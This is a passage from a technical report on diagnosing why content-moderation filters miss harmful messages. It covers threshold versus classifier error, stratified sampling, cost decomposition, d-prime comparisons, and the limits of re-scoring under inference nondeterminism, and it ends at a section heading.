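The acceptable flag rate can also depend on what a flag triggers. In a two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. That rate was acceptable because a flag at the first stage led only to a second check, not a refusal. An investigator who applied the 0.1% limit for refusals to the first stage would blame the classifier for misses that a lower threshold could have prevented without flagging too much traffic.

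The count doesn't depend on the tolerance, so an investigator can publish it and let others apply their own limit. A is a threshold failure for anyone who tolerates 900 or more false alarms a day, and a classifier failure for anyone who tolerates fewer. B is a classifier failure even at a tolerance of 10%, or 100,000 false alarms a day, so its verdict is much harder to dispute than A's. For a case like A, the operator should have written down its tolerance before the incident. Otherwise it can defend the old threshold by claiming that it would never have accepted more than 500 false alarms.

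### What one message can't show

One message isn't enough to tell how often a filter fails in the same way. B might have scored 0.12 because of one odd phrase, or because the classifier fails on a whole topic. A language model's judgment can even depend on details of its instructions that have nothing to do with the content. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", two of the four models tested switched from making mainly one kind of error to mainly the other on some benchmarks. Finding a pattern and assessing the total harm from errors both require many missed messages.

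One message is still enough to show that a fault exists. C proves that a flagged message can reach a user, so the operator can start looking for the reason before a second complaint arrives. The investigation of A also tells the investigator about other messages, because the reviewers judged 25 of the 200 they read to be harmful. About 100 harmful messages a day are therefore probably getting through in that narrow range of scores.

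### Judging the threshold in hindsight

Calling A a threshold failure doesn't mean that the operator was negligent. The operator chose 0.80 before anyone had seen A, and 0.74 looks like an obvious choice in hindsight only because A scored 0.74.

People who test classifiers also try to avoid fitting the threshold to the test data. For the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind chose thresholds on one set of data and tested them on different kinds of data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares two ways of setting thresholds. The first picks the best threshold for each measure after seeing the test data, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 10%. The second fixes a single threshold beforehand, using a separate tenth of the harmless data. The paper repeats the second method with 500 different splits of the data to measure how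 much the first inflates the results, and attributes the gap to the freedom to pick a different threshold for each measure. An investigator who picks a threshold to catch one known message has even more freedom.

The operator may also have had a good reason to choose 0.80, which left room for false alarms to rise if harmless traffic changed. The five monitors set to flag 1% of WildChat flagged up to 3.6 times as large a share of the other collection. An increase of that size would have raised the invented filter's false alarms from 200 to 720 a day, still within the limit. At 0.74, doubling the false alarms would have raised them to 1,800 a day, which is over the limit.

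To judge the operator fairly, an investigator needs to know how it chose the 0.80 threshold, what data it had at the time and whether it rechecked the threshold as traffic changed. The case against the operator would be stronger if users had already reported other harmful messages that scored between 0.74 and 0.80, and nobody had reviewed the threshold.

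## Separating classifier error from threshold error across many items

An operator who wants to know whether the classifier or the threshold causes most of a filter's errors has to count the misses, including the ones nobody complained about. Complaints are a poor measure of how many misses there are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. That share correlates only weakly with the user reports that Pinterest confirms. Many harms go unreported, and some users don't report content they were looking for.

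False alarms are much easier to count than misses, because they are all among the flagged items. Misses are scattered through everything that passed, where perhaps one item in 1,000 is harmful. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a plain random sample therefore needs a very large number of labels to give a usable estimate of recall.

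### Sampling by score band

The investigator can reduce the work by dividing the messages into bands by classifier score, having reviewers label a random sample from each band, and scaling each result up to the size of the band. The table shows this method, called stratified sampling, for the invented filter that handles 1,000,000 messages a day at a threshold of 0.80, with 1,000 labels for each band.

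| Score | Messages | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the band | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 900,000 | 1 | 900 | 23 to 5,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 80,000 | 10 | 800 | 380 to 1,460 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 18,000 | 200 | 3,600 | 3,200 to 4,100 |
| 0.8 and above | 2,000 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,760 to 1,840 |

The estimates add up to 7,100 harmful messages a day. The filter flags 1,800 of them, so its recall is about 25%. It still handles 99.5% of all messages correctly, since almost all of them are harmless and pass.

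Wei and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. They used 1.7 million reader comments from news sites and built a crude filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They are concerned about the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the term, so a platform could report only the 95%.

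In the invented sample, each harmful message found in the top band represents two messages, while the single one found in the lowest band represents 900. If the reviewers had drawn a slightly different thousand messages, they might have found none or three in the lowest band. The true number there could plausibly be between 23 and 5,000, and that uncertainty alone means the filter's recall could be anywhere from 16% to 29%. The lowest band also contains the kinds of harm the classifier doesn't recognise at all, which are therefore the hardest part of the filter's performance to measure. To get within 20% of the true figure for this band, reviewers would have to label about 96,000 messages from it.

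A better division of the labels helps a little. For a fixed total, the most precise estimate comes from giving each band a number of labels in proportion to

N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the number of messages in the band and p is the share that are harmful. In the example, about 2,600 of the 4,000 labels should go to the lowest band and only about 50 to the highest. The typical error of the total then falls from about 960 messages to 700.

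Nobody knows p in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each band first and using the results to divide the remaining labels among the bands. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot. Otherwise, a band whose pilot contained no harmful items would get no more labels. They also recommend bands that hold equal numbers of items. In their tests, the best plans needed about half as many labels as a random sample, while the worst plans saved no labels.

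The bands can come from a different classifier than the one under investigation. Wei and colleagues studied a filter that only matched words, but they sorted the comments with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on other comments from the same collection. A second classifier with different weaknesses may give high scores to messages the first one overlooks, so reviewers find them sooner. If it sorts badly, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because people decide which items are harmful and every item has a known chance of selection.

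Pinterest's system does without bands. The chance that it picks an item is proportional to

views × (score + a small constant)

and it divides by that chance afterwards, so that heavily sampled items don't count for too much. The constant ensures that even an item with a score of almost zero can enter the sample. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. This setting suits Pinterest's aim of tracking how much harmful content people see. An investigator looking for blind spots would want to shift labels the other way, towards the low scores.

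### When the labels are wrong

A reviewer who makes very few mistakes can still ruin the estimate for the lowest band. Let r be the share of harmful items that the labeller correctly calls harmful, and f the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly calls harmful. Dobi and colleagues give the share of items that will end up with a harmful label:

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

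If the true share is 0.1% and f is also 0.1%, about half of the items labelled harmful are harmless. The effect of r is much smaller, because a labeller who overlooks a tenth of the harmful items lowers the estimate by a tenth.

The formula can be turned round to correct the estimate:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

In the lowest band, the measured share is one in 1,000. If f is also one in 1,000, the corrected share is zero, and the estimate of harmful messages falls from 900 to zero. The investigator should therefore ask several experts to read that one message before relying on the estimate. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. When a figure jumps, experts similarly check the positive labels that contributed most to it, and they usually find that the model's false positives are borderline cases. Checking positive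 labels doesn't reveal harmful items that the labeller missed, so the investigator also needs to estimate r from items with known answers.

### Splitting the cost between classifier and threshold

A recall of 25% doesn't by itself show that the classifier is poor, because 3,600 of the 5,300 missed messages scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught them but caused 14,400 more false alarms. Whether that would be better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

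Researchers in speaker recognition, who build systems that decide whether two recordings are of the same person, have a method for this. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, showed how to divide a detector's cost into two components. One is due to discrimination, or how well the scores separate the two classes, and the other to calibration. Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, set out the cost of using one particular threshold. With counts in place of their rates, it is

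cost(t) = cost of a miss × misses at t + cost of a false alarm × false alarms at t

The investigator computes this cost for every threshold. The lowest value is the classifier's share, since no choice of threshold could have avoided it. The rest of the cost at the threshold actually used is the threshold's share:

threshold's share = cost(threshold used) − lowest cost(t)

The next table does this for the invented filter, with a false alarm costing 1.

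| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5,300 | 200 | 53,200 | 10,800 |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 14,600 | 31,600 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 900 | 93,800 | 102,800 | 95,600 |
| Flag nothing | 7,100 | 0 | 71,000 | 14,200 |

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. The operator used 0.8, so the threshold accounts for 21,600 of the 53,200 and the classifier for the other 31,600. If a miss is only as bad as two false alarms, 0.8 is the best of the three and the threshold's share is zero, even though the filter, its scores and its recall of 25% are the same.

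A quicker way to find the best threshold is to apply the decision rule that Brümmer and de Villiers use, which flags an item if the expected loss from letting it through is at least the expected loss from flagging it. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag an item when its chance of being harmful is at least 1 in 11, or about 9%. It should therefore flag messages in the band from 0.5 to 0.8, where 20% are harmful, but not those in the band below, where only 1% are. By the same rule, a threshold of 0.5 beats the other two as long as a miss is between 4 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who can't say whether a miss is 10 or 50 times as bad doesn't need to decide, because both lead to the same threshold.

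An investigator can estimate the threshold's share of the misses with some confidence, but the classifier's share is much less certain. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 changes the outcome only for the band between them, where the reviewers found 200 harmful messages. The interval for that band puts the threshold's share between about 17,000 and 27,000 misses. The classifier's share includes the misses in the lowest band, whose estimate is based on one message, so it could be as low as 23,000 or as high as 73,000.

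Brümmer and de Villiers cite Doddington's rule of 30, a rule of thumb that an error rate is trustworthy only if the test contains at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold in question. The reviewers' sample has 211 misses and 100 false alarms at a threshold of 0.8, but only 11 misses at 0.5.

The table also covers only three thresholds, and the true minimum may lie between them. Given these estimates, the threshold's share of 21,600 is therefore a lower limit, and the classifier's share is an upper limit.

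### A cost and a limit can disagree

The operator of this filter had set a limit of 1,000 false alarms a day, and a threshold of 0.5 causes 14,600. Within that limit, the operator could have lowered the threshold only to about 0.74, the score of the missed message A. At 0.74, the filter produces 5,200 misses and 900 false alarms, for a cost of 52,900. When the comparison is with 0.74 instead of 0.5, the part of the cost due to the threshold falls from 21,600 to about 300.

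The limit accounts for the remaining 21,300. If the limit reflects the number of reviewers the operator can afford, that figure is a reason to hire more. If nobody remembers where the limit came from, it conflicts with the claim that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the operator has to change one of the two. An investigator who chooses between the limit and the cost after the incident can place most of the blame on either the classifier or the threshold. The operator should therefore write the costs down beforehand, as with the tolerance for a single message. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) advises setting them together with experts in the task.

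### Worse than no filter

Ferrer recommends dividing a system's cost by the cost of the best policy that ignores the input, such as flagging nothing or everything. For the invented filter, with a miss assigned a cost of 10, flagging nothing costs 71,000. The ratio is 0.75 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.45 at 0.5, and 1.45 at 0.2. Because the ratio at 0.2 is above 1, the operator would do better to switch the filter off than to run it at that threshold.

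A ratio above 1 always points to a fault in how the system turns scores into decisions. With the right threshold, the ratio could not exceed 1, even if the classifier gave random scores, because a threshold above every score flags nothing and a threshold below every score flags everything.

The ratio and the split both assume one set of costs. A vendor such as OpenAI provides scores to developers who can choose their own thresholds, so it needs a measure that covers many costs. Brümmer and du Preez proposed one for speaker recognition, later called Cllr. It averages the cost over the full range of thresholds, and a system whose scores carry no information gets a value of 1. Researchers find the part due to discrimination by recomputing Cllr after rescaling the scores in the most favourable way that keeps their order. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*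 (2021) treats the drop as the percentage of the cost due to miscalibration. For a filter with one threshold, the corresponding figure is the threshold's share of the total, which is 41% in the example where a miss costs 10.

### Comparing two periods with d′

Sometimes the investigator has only the filter's recall and false alarm rate from before and after the failure. If recall fell from 90% to 70% between two months, the cause could be a higher threshold or a worse classifier, but a higher threshold would also have reduced the false alarm rate.

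Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to perception, combines the two rates into one number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard normal curve, a bell curve, below which that share lies. z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(1%) is −2.33. The theory assumes that the scores of harmless items form one bell curve and those of harmful items form another with the same spread, further to the right. d′ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves. Moving it changes the shares of harmful and harmless items that are flagged, but does not change d′.

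| | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 1% | 3.61 |
| After, first possibility | 70% | 0.1% | 3.61 |
| After, second possibility | 70% | 1% | 2.85 |

If false alarms fell from 1% to 0.1%, d′ has stayed the same, so the classifier separates harmful from harmless items as well as before. The threshold has risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation relative to the scores, perhaps because someone raised it or because a new version of the classifier gives lower scores to everything. If false alarms stayed at 1%, the threshold has not moved relative to the harmless items' scores, but the harmful items' scores have moved closer to them. The classifier has become worse at recognising the harmful items it now receives, either because the classifier changed or because the items did.

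Real scores seldom form two bell curves of equal width, and when they don't, d′ can change even if only the threshold has moved. Brümmer and de Villiers illustrate their methods with artificial scores in which the class to be detected has twice the spread of the other and a centre 3 units higher. With a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, recall is 63% and d′ is 2.66. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to 0.1% lowers recall to 48% and raises d′ to 3.05, so someone who saw only those numbers would conclude that the classifier had improved.

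The invented filter has a milder form of this problem. Its d′ is about 2.9 at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 but about 2.5 at 0.2, even though the classifier is the same. The value is lower at 0.2 because 900 harmful messages score below even that threshold, so the filter still misses them. If d′ fell by 0.4 between two months and someone had also lowered the threshold, the drop would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier had become worse.

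An investigator who has all the scores doesn't need to assume a shape for the curves. They can set the second month's threshold so that false alarms return to 1%, then see whether recall returns to 90%, provided reviewers have labelled enough of both months' traffic. d′ is for cases where the scores are missing, such as published test results.

### What published error rates can settle

Hu reports such rates for four guard models, which are built specifically for moderation, in the same benchmark that tested six general-purpose models. The figures are averages over six collections of about 200 English items each, half of them harmful. The d′ values were calculated for this report from those averages, so they are rough.

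| Guard | False alarm rate | Miss rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 2.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.8 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 1.9 |

Llama Guard 3 misses three times as many harmful items as WildGuard but raises about a third as many false alarms. Much of the difference could be due to the threshold. If the bell-curve assumption holds, lowering Llama Guard 3's threshold until its false alarm rate matched WildGuard's 13.1% would reduce its miss rate to about 17%, removing about three quarters of the difference in their miss rates.

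But that calculation depends entirely on the assumption. The table records one native decision per item for each guard, so it gives only one point on the curve that links the guard's false alarms to its misses, and that point doesn't determine the rest of the curve. Lowering Llama Guard 3's threshold slightly would catch most of the harmful items it missed if they scored just below the threshold, but even a large reduction wouldn't catch them if they scored near zero.

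The table is an unreliable ranking of classifiers for other reasons too. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlap with the collections named after them, which may inflate their results. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a collection with 14 harm categories. Many of those items may fall outside its policy, a problem that neither a new threshold nor more training on the same four types would fix.

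The published averages don't show how much of ShieldGemma's 50.2% is due to its threshold. Hu has also published the confidence scores and decisions for every item, so anyone could find out by applying other thresholds to the same items and drawing each guard's full curve.

In Meta's own English tests, Llama Guard 3 had a false alarm rate of 4.0% and a recall of 93.1%, which give a d′ of 3.2. In the benchmark, its false alarm rate is similar, at 4.8%, but its recall is only 65.5%. Because the false alarm rates are so close, a different threshold can't easily explain a drop in recall of almost 28 points. More likely, the benchmark contains harms that Llama Guard 3 recognises less well or that Meta's categories don't include.

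One pair of rates can also be enough to convict a threshold. Hu compares the general-purpose models with a cost formula of the same kind as the one from speaker recognition:

R = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

π is the share of traffic that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. According to Hu, OLMo-2-7B is the best choice when at most 5% of traffic is harmful (π ≤ 0.05). If 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful and both errors count equally (λ = 1), OLMo misses 27 and raises 93 false alarms, for a total of 120 errors. Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six models, makes 181 errors, and flagging nothing would result in 50, all of them misses.

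By Ferrer's standard, even the preferred model is worse than no filter in this case. A high enough threshold would bring OLMo's cost down to 50 whatever its scores look like, so at least 70 of the 120 must be due to its threshold. Both models do better than no filter if a miss counts as much as ten false alarms. The cost is then 500 for flagging nothing, 364 for OLMo and 220 for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Differences that averages hide

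Error rates averaged over all traffic can hide a problem or suggest the wrong cause, because different groups of items can have different threshold or classifier problems. In Hu's benchmark, Mistral-7B flags 40% of harmless items and misses 10% of harmful ones on average, which suggests that it needs a higher threshold. This is true on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, where the model flags 61% of the harmless statements and misses none of the harmful ones. On BeaverTails, however, it flags 22% of harmless items and misses 38% of harmful ones. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms on ToxiGen but add misses on BeaverTails.

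The same thing can happen between languages. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.8 receives 1,000 harmful messages a day in Portuguese and 1,000 in Polish, and catches half in each language.

| | Portuguese | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages scoring 0.8 or more | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful messages scoring 0.5 to 0.8 | 400 | 50 |
| Harmful messages scoring below 0.5 | 100 | 450 |
| Harmless messages scoring 0.5 to 0.8 | 600 | 600 |

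Recall is 50% in both Portuguese and Polish, so the operator can't tell from recall alone which language would benefit from a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise recall to 90% in Portuguese but only 55% in Polish, with 600 more false alarms in each language. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the operator should lower the threshold for Portuguese but not for Polish, where the classifier fails to recognise almost half of the harm.

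Operators often use one threshold for everyone. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports that researchers in that field often tune a system to the threshold with the lowest overall weighted error before comparing it with others. The largest group has the most influence on that threshold. A smaller group whose scores run lower can have many more misses than it would with its own threshold. Operators have to compute the split between classifier error and threshold error for each group to see this, because the threshold's share of the total error may be zero.

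In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3's recall was almost 13 points lower on the multilingual test than in English. The false alarm rate was also slightly lower, which suggests a slightly stricter operating point, but on the bell-curve assumption that would explain only about one point of the drop in recall. The other eleven or so would be due to the classifier, unless the multilingual test contained harder items. Hu's benchmark doesn't allow a similar comparison, because it is in English and gives no results by dialect or social group.

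Averages can also mislead when compared over time. Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% in English and 50% in Portuguese, and the Portuguese share of harmful messages grows from 10% to 40%. Overall recall falls from 86% to 74%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the recall in each language are unchanged. An investigator who looked only at overall recall might search for a fault in the latest update.

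Pinterest stores how many views each sampled item received in each segment, such as the viewer's country or the age of the content. Dobi and colleagues can then compute the prevalence for any segment from the same daily sample, without a new study for each one. But a small segment gets few labels. If a tenth of the invented filter's traffic is in Portuguese, the 1,000 labelled messages from the lowest band include only about 100 in Portuguese, and most likely none of them is harmful. Zero out of 100 is still compatible with about 3,300 harmful messages among the 90,000 Portuguese ones in that band. An operator who suspects that the filter misses harmful messages in one language has to draw a separate, larger sample of messages in that language.

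## Running old content through the classifier again

The methods so far need the score the filter gave each message at the time. If nobody logged the score but someone kept the text, an investigator can run the text through a classifier again, which is called re-scoring. The new score is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which classifier produced it and with what settings.

### Three questions, three different runs

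| Question | What to run | Input |
|---|---|---|
| What did the filter score then? | The version in use at the time | The same text, context and settings as at the time |
| Would today's filter catch the message? | The current version, with the current threshold | Whatever the filter would receive today |
| Was the message harmful? | A stronger model, or a person | Everything needed to understand the message |

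Only the score the classifier gave when it first processed the content can show whether the classifier, the threshold or the action failed. Running the content through today's filter shows whether users are still at risk, and having a stronger model label it shows whether there was an error at all.

For example, a message gets through in March, when the threshold is 0.80. The operator upgrades the classifier in June and investigates in September. The March version scores the message 0.35, the current version scores it 0.91, and a stronger model classifies it as harmful with 97% confidence. Someone who mistakes either the 0.91 or the 97% for the March score will wrongly conclude that the filter flagged the message, and will look for a bug in the blocking step. If they use the 97%, they may also accuse the operator of ignoring a near-certain warning.

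Rescoring can also lead to the opposite error. If the March version gives 0.91 and the current version 0.35, an operator who sees only the current score may conclude that the March version missed the content, when it had recognised the content and the filter had failed to act. The origin of the moderation scores is disputed in the lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI, and scans of stored traffic, such as Anthropic's in 2026, raise the same question of what a later score can show.

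If the operator added the missed message to the training data after the incident, today's filter will probably catch that message but may still miss others like it. Scoring several reworded versions is therefore a better test than rescoring the original alone.

When a stronger model supplies the labels, it is safer to ask it about one message at a time. Putting twenty messages in one prompt can save money, but *Judged in Company* (2026) found that the verdict on an item then depends on the other items in the prompt. In its tests on harm and grading, regrouping the items changed 14% to 38% of verdicts where the model was unsure of an item on its own, and 6% to 21% where it was sure. A larger model doesn't necessarily help. In the Qwen3 family, batching changed 12.9% of decisions at 4 billion parameters and 12.8% at 8 billion.

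The labeller should also be independent of the filter. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes how researchers used Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, both to label training data and to grade the models trained on those labels. Models that had learned Perspective's mistakes got good grades because Perspective made the same mistakes when grading them. An operator runs a similar risk if it uses a model closely related to its own classifier to judge whether an old miss was harmful.

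### Reproducing the original score

To find out what score the filter gave the content at the time, the investigator has to recreate the conditions of the original run. The log fields described earlier record most of those conditions.

1. Restore the version. An operator who runs an open model such as Llama Guard can keep a copy of every version. A developer who uses OpenAI's service can request the dated model that OpenAI lists, for as long as OpenAI offers it. If the version is uncertain, recorded results can help to identify it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran OpenAI's older text-only model on texts for which they had recorded results. The outputs matched, so they could date the older model's results to July 2024.
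2. Prepare the text in the same way. If the filter stripped out links or formatting, the re-run has to do so too. For a classifier that works from a written policy, the policy is part of the version. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers keep track of versions of such prompts no more carefully than they did with models.
3. Supply the same context, which may be only the latest user message.
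4. Cut the text at the same point. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, and its published documentation did not mention this limit. An investigator who splits a 2,000-character comment into four parts to be thorough will score about 1,500 characters that the service ignored.
5. Use the same categories and read the same field of the reply. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, compared two benchmarks that used Perspective. One took the score for the whole text, and the other took the score for the first section that the service had picked out. The same text could therefore get two different scores from one reply.
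6. Use the same formula, number format and hardware if possible, because these can change the score slightly.

When an answer is streamed, the filter may have made its decision before the answer was complete, so the investigator also has to score the partial text that the classifier saw. In this example, the service releases an answer in blocks of 400 characters, and it releases each block after the classifier has scored everything up to the end of that block. The threshold is 0.80, and the dangerous instruction is in the second block.

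| Text scored | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.22 | First block released |
| First 800 characters | 0.55 | Second block released, with the instruction |
| First 1,200 characters | 0.86 | Answer stopped |

The block worked but came one step too late, and the score of 0.55 explains this failure. Re-scoring the complete answer gives 0.86, which wrongly suggests that the filter recognised the danger but the block failed. The complete text is the right input for OpenAI's own moderation of streamed answers, however, because OpenAI scores the answer only once it is finished.

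### Why identical inputs can get different scores

Even a perfect reconstruction may not give the original score. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00 because each 0.004 is rounded away, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

A language model performs a huge number of such additions, and their order can depend on other people's traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several requests in a batch to save time, and that graphics processors (GPUs) split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same message can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who consider this varying load the main reason nearly all language-model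 services give inconsistent results, whatever type of chip they run on.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists other causes, including the type of GPU and the software routines that carry out the sums. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, other requests in the batch can also affect which experts a token reaches, according to *DiFR* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that higher numerical precision reduces the rounding errors. But re-scoring in higher precision than the filter used won't reproduce the original sum, because the new one will be more accurate.

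Classifiers such as Llama Guard use a token's probability as their score. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary in four open language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on four types of GPU. They ran each test question 50 times, alongside up to 15 other questions. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

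The average is reassuring mainly because most of the probabilities were close to zero, where little can change. Between 0.1 and 0.9 the variation was much larger, and it grew with the size of the batch. Fu and colleagues trace this to the last step of the calculation. With only two possible tokens, "unsafe" and "safe", the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the raw values that the model calculates for the two tokens. Rounding disturbs the raw values by about the same amount everywhere, but the curve is steepest in the middle. The table shows what happens if d increases by 0.1, an amount picked for illustration.

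| Original score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 0.98 | 0.982 | 0.002 |

A message that scored 0.02 will score close to 0.02 again, so rounding cannot explain a miss that far below the threshold. Scores near a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8 are less stable, and a small difference there can change the verdict. Fu and colleagues did not test guard models, but the formula applies to any score calculated this way.

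When a filter stores only the word "safe" or "unsafe", rounding changes the stored word only if the two were almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 predictions that a small language model made one at a time with the same predictions made in batches of 32. The most likely token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the raw values of the top two tokens had differed by less than 0.05. If those were the only two options, their probabilities would be at most about 51% and 49%. So if re-running the same version on the same input turns "safe" into "unsafe", the original score was probably very close to 0.5.

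Before drawing that conclusion, the investigator should read both replies. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) studied whether batching makes chatbots refuse different requests. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. The rest were errors by the software that sorted the replies, which could misclassify a refusal when the model worded it differently.

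Filters that reason in text before they decide, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can vary more between runs. If the software picks each token at random according to its probability, two runs on the same content can reason differently and reach opposite verdicts. A single re-run then gives only one of the verdicts the filter could have reached.

Dai and colleagues found this kind of variation in refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked it to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages and ran some requests 100 times. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker". "Anti-abortion movements" had passed in the regular tests, but GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times out of 100. A single re-run would probably have produced a refusal, and an investigator could not have told whether the model had changed or the original pass had been luck. When a filter varies like this, the share of runs in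 which it flags a message is more informative than any single verdict. With 75 flags in 100 runs, the true share is probably between 65% and 83%.

Operators can remove the variation due to batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, in which the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch size. According to *DiFR*, such methods give identical results as long as the model, the software and the hardware stay the same. An investigator can rely on this to reproduce the original score only if the filter was already running in such a mode at the time of the incident. Otherwise, every re-run in this mode will give the same score, but that score may differ from the original.

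### Measuring the re-scoring error

The investigator doesn't have to know how much each of these effects contributes, because it is possible to measure their total. An operator who has lost one message's score usually still has scores for others from the same week. The investigator re-scores some of those messages in exactly the same way as the message under investigation and calculates

re-scoring error = regenerated score − logged score

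Suppose the logged score has been lost for message A from the earlier example, which got past a filter with a threshold of 0.80. Re-scoring the message gives 0.74. If 99% of the errors in this part of the scale are no larger than 0.03, the original score was very probably between 0.71 and 0.77.

| Regenerated score | Probable original score | Did the filter flag the message? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.77 | No |
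| 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.82 | Unclear |
| 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.87 | Yes |

A regenerated score of 0.74 rules out an action failure. A score of 0.79 could mean either that the threshold was too high or that the block failed. A score of 0.84 for a message that got through suggests an action failure.

The uncertainty matters again when the investigator counts false alarms. A threshold of 0.74 would have kept false alarms within the operator's limit of 1,000 a day, but A may have scored as low as 0.71. If a threshold of 0.71 would have caused 1,300 false alarms, the investigator can't say whether a threshold within the limit would have caught A. Message B scored 0.12, and missing it would have been a classifier failure even if its true score had been 0.15 or 0.20.

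The check needs a few hundred messages. If 300 messages all have errors within 0.03, the investigator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of similar messages have larger errors. With 30 messages, that limit rises to almost 10%.

To find out what a message that now scores 0.74 scored originally, the investigator should re-score messages from the whole range of logged scores, select those that now score close to 0.74, and look at their logged scores. Selecting messages with logged scores near 0.74 would leave out those that originally scored much lower, which can be numerous because most traffic has low scores. The invented filter gives 900,000 messages a day a score below 0.2 and 18,000 a score between 0.5 and 0.8. If re-scoring moved just one in 1,000 of the low-scoring messages into the 0.5 to 0.8 band, those 900 would make up about 5% of the band.

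The pattern of errors helps to find mistakes in the reconstruction.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Small errors in both directions | Rounding |
| Nearly all scores too high, or nearly all too low | Different version, or different formula for the score |
| Most errors tiny, a few very large | Different context or a different cut-off for some messages |
| Repeated runs of one text disagree | Batching or random choices during reasoning |

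To check for the last pattern, the investigator can run each text twice under the same conditions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* did this with each sequence run on its own and found no changes, so it could attribute the 62 changed tokens to batching. If repeated runs match each other but not the log, the cause is probably a difference in version, input or settings.

Averaging many re-runs removes the random variation from the regenerated score, but not from the original score, which came from a single run. If both scores vary equally and independently, averaging reduces the typical error by at most 29%. An error of 0.03 would shrink to about 0.02, which is still too large to settle a case at 0.79.

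An operator who logged only flags can check whether re-scoring reproduces them, though this won't reveal small errors in the new scores. If the operator logged nothing, repeated runs will show how much the scores vary now, but not how far they are from the originals. In that case, the operator can't draw a conclusion from a new score close to the threshold.

### How far scores moved in Perspective API

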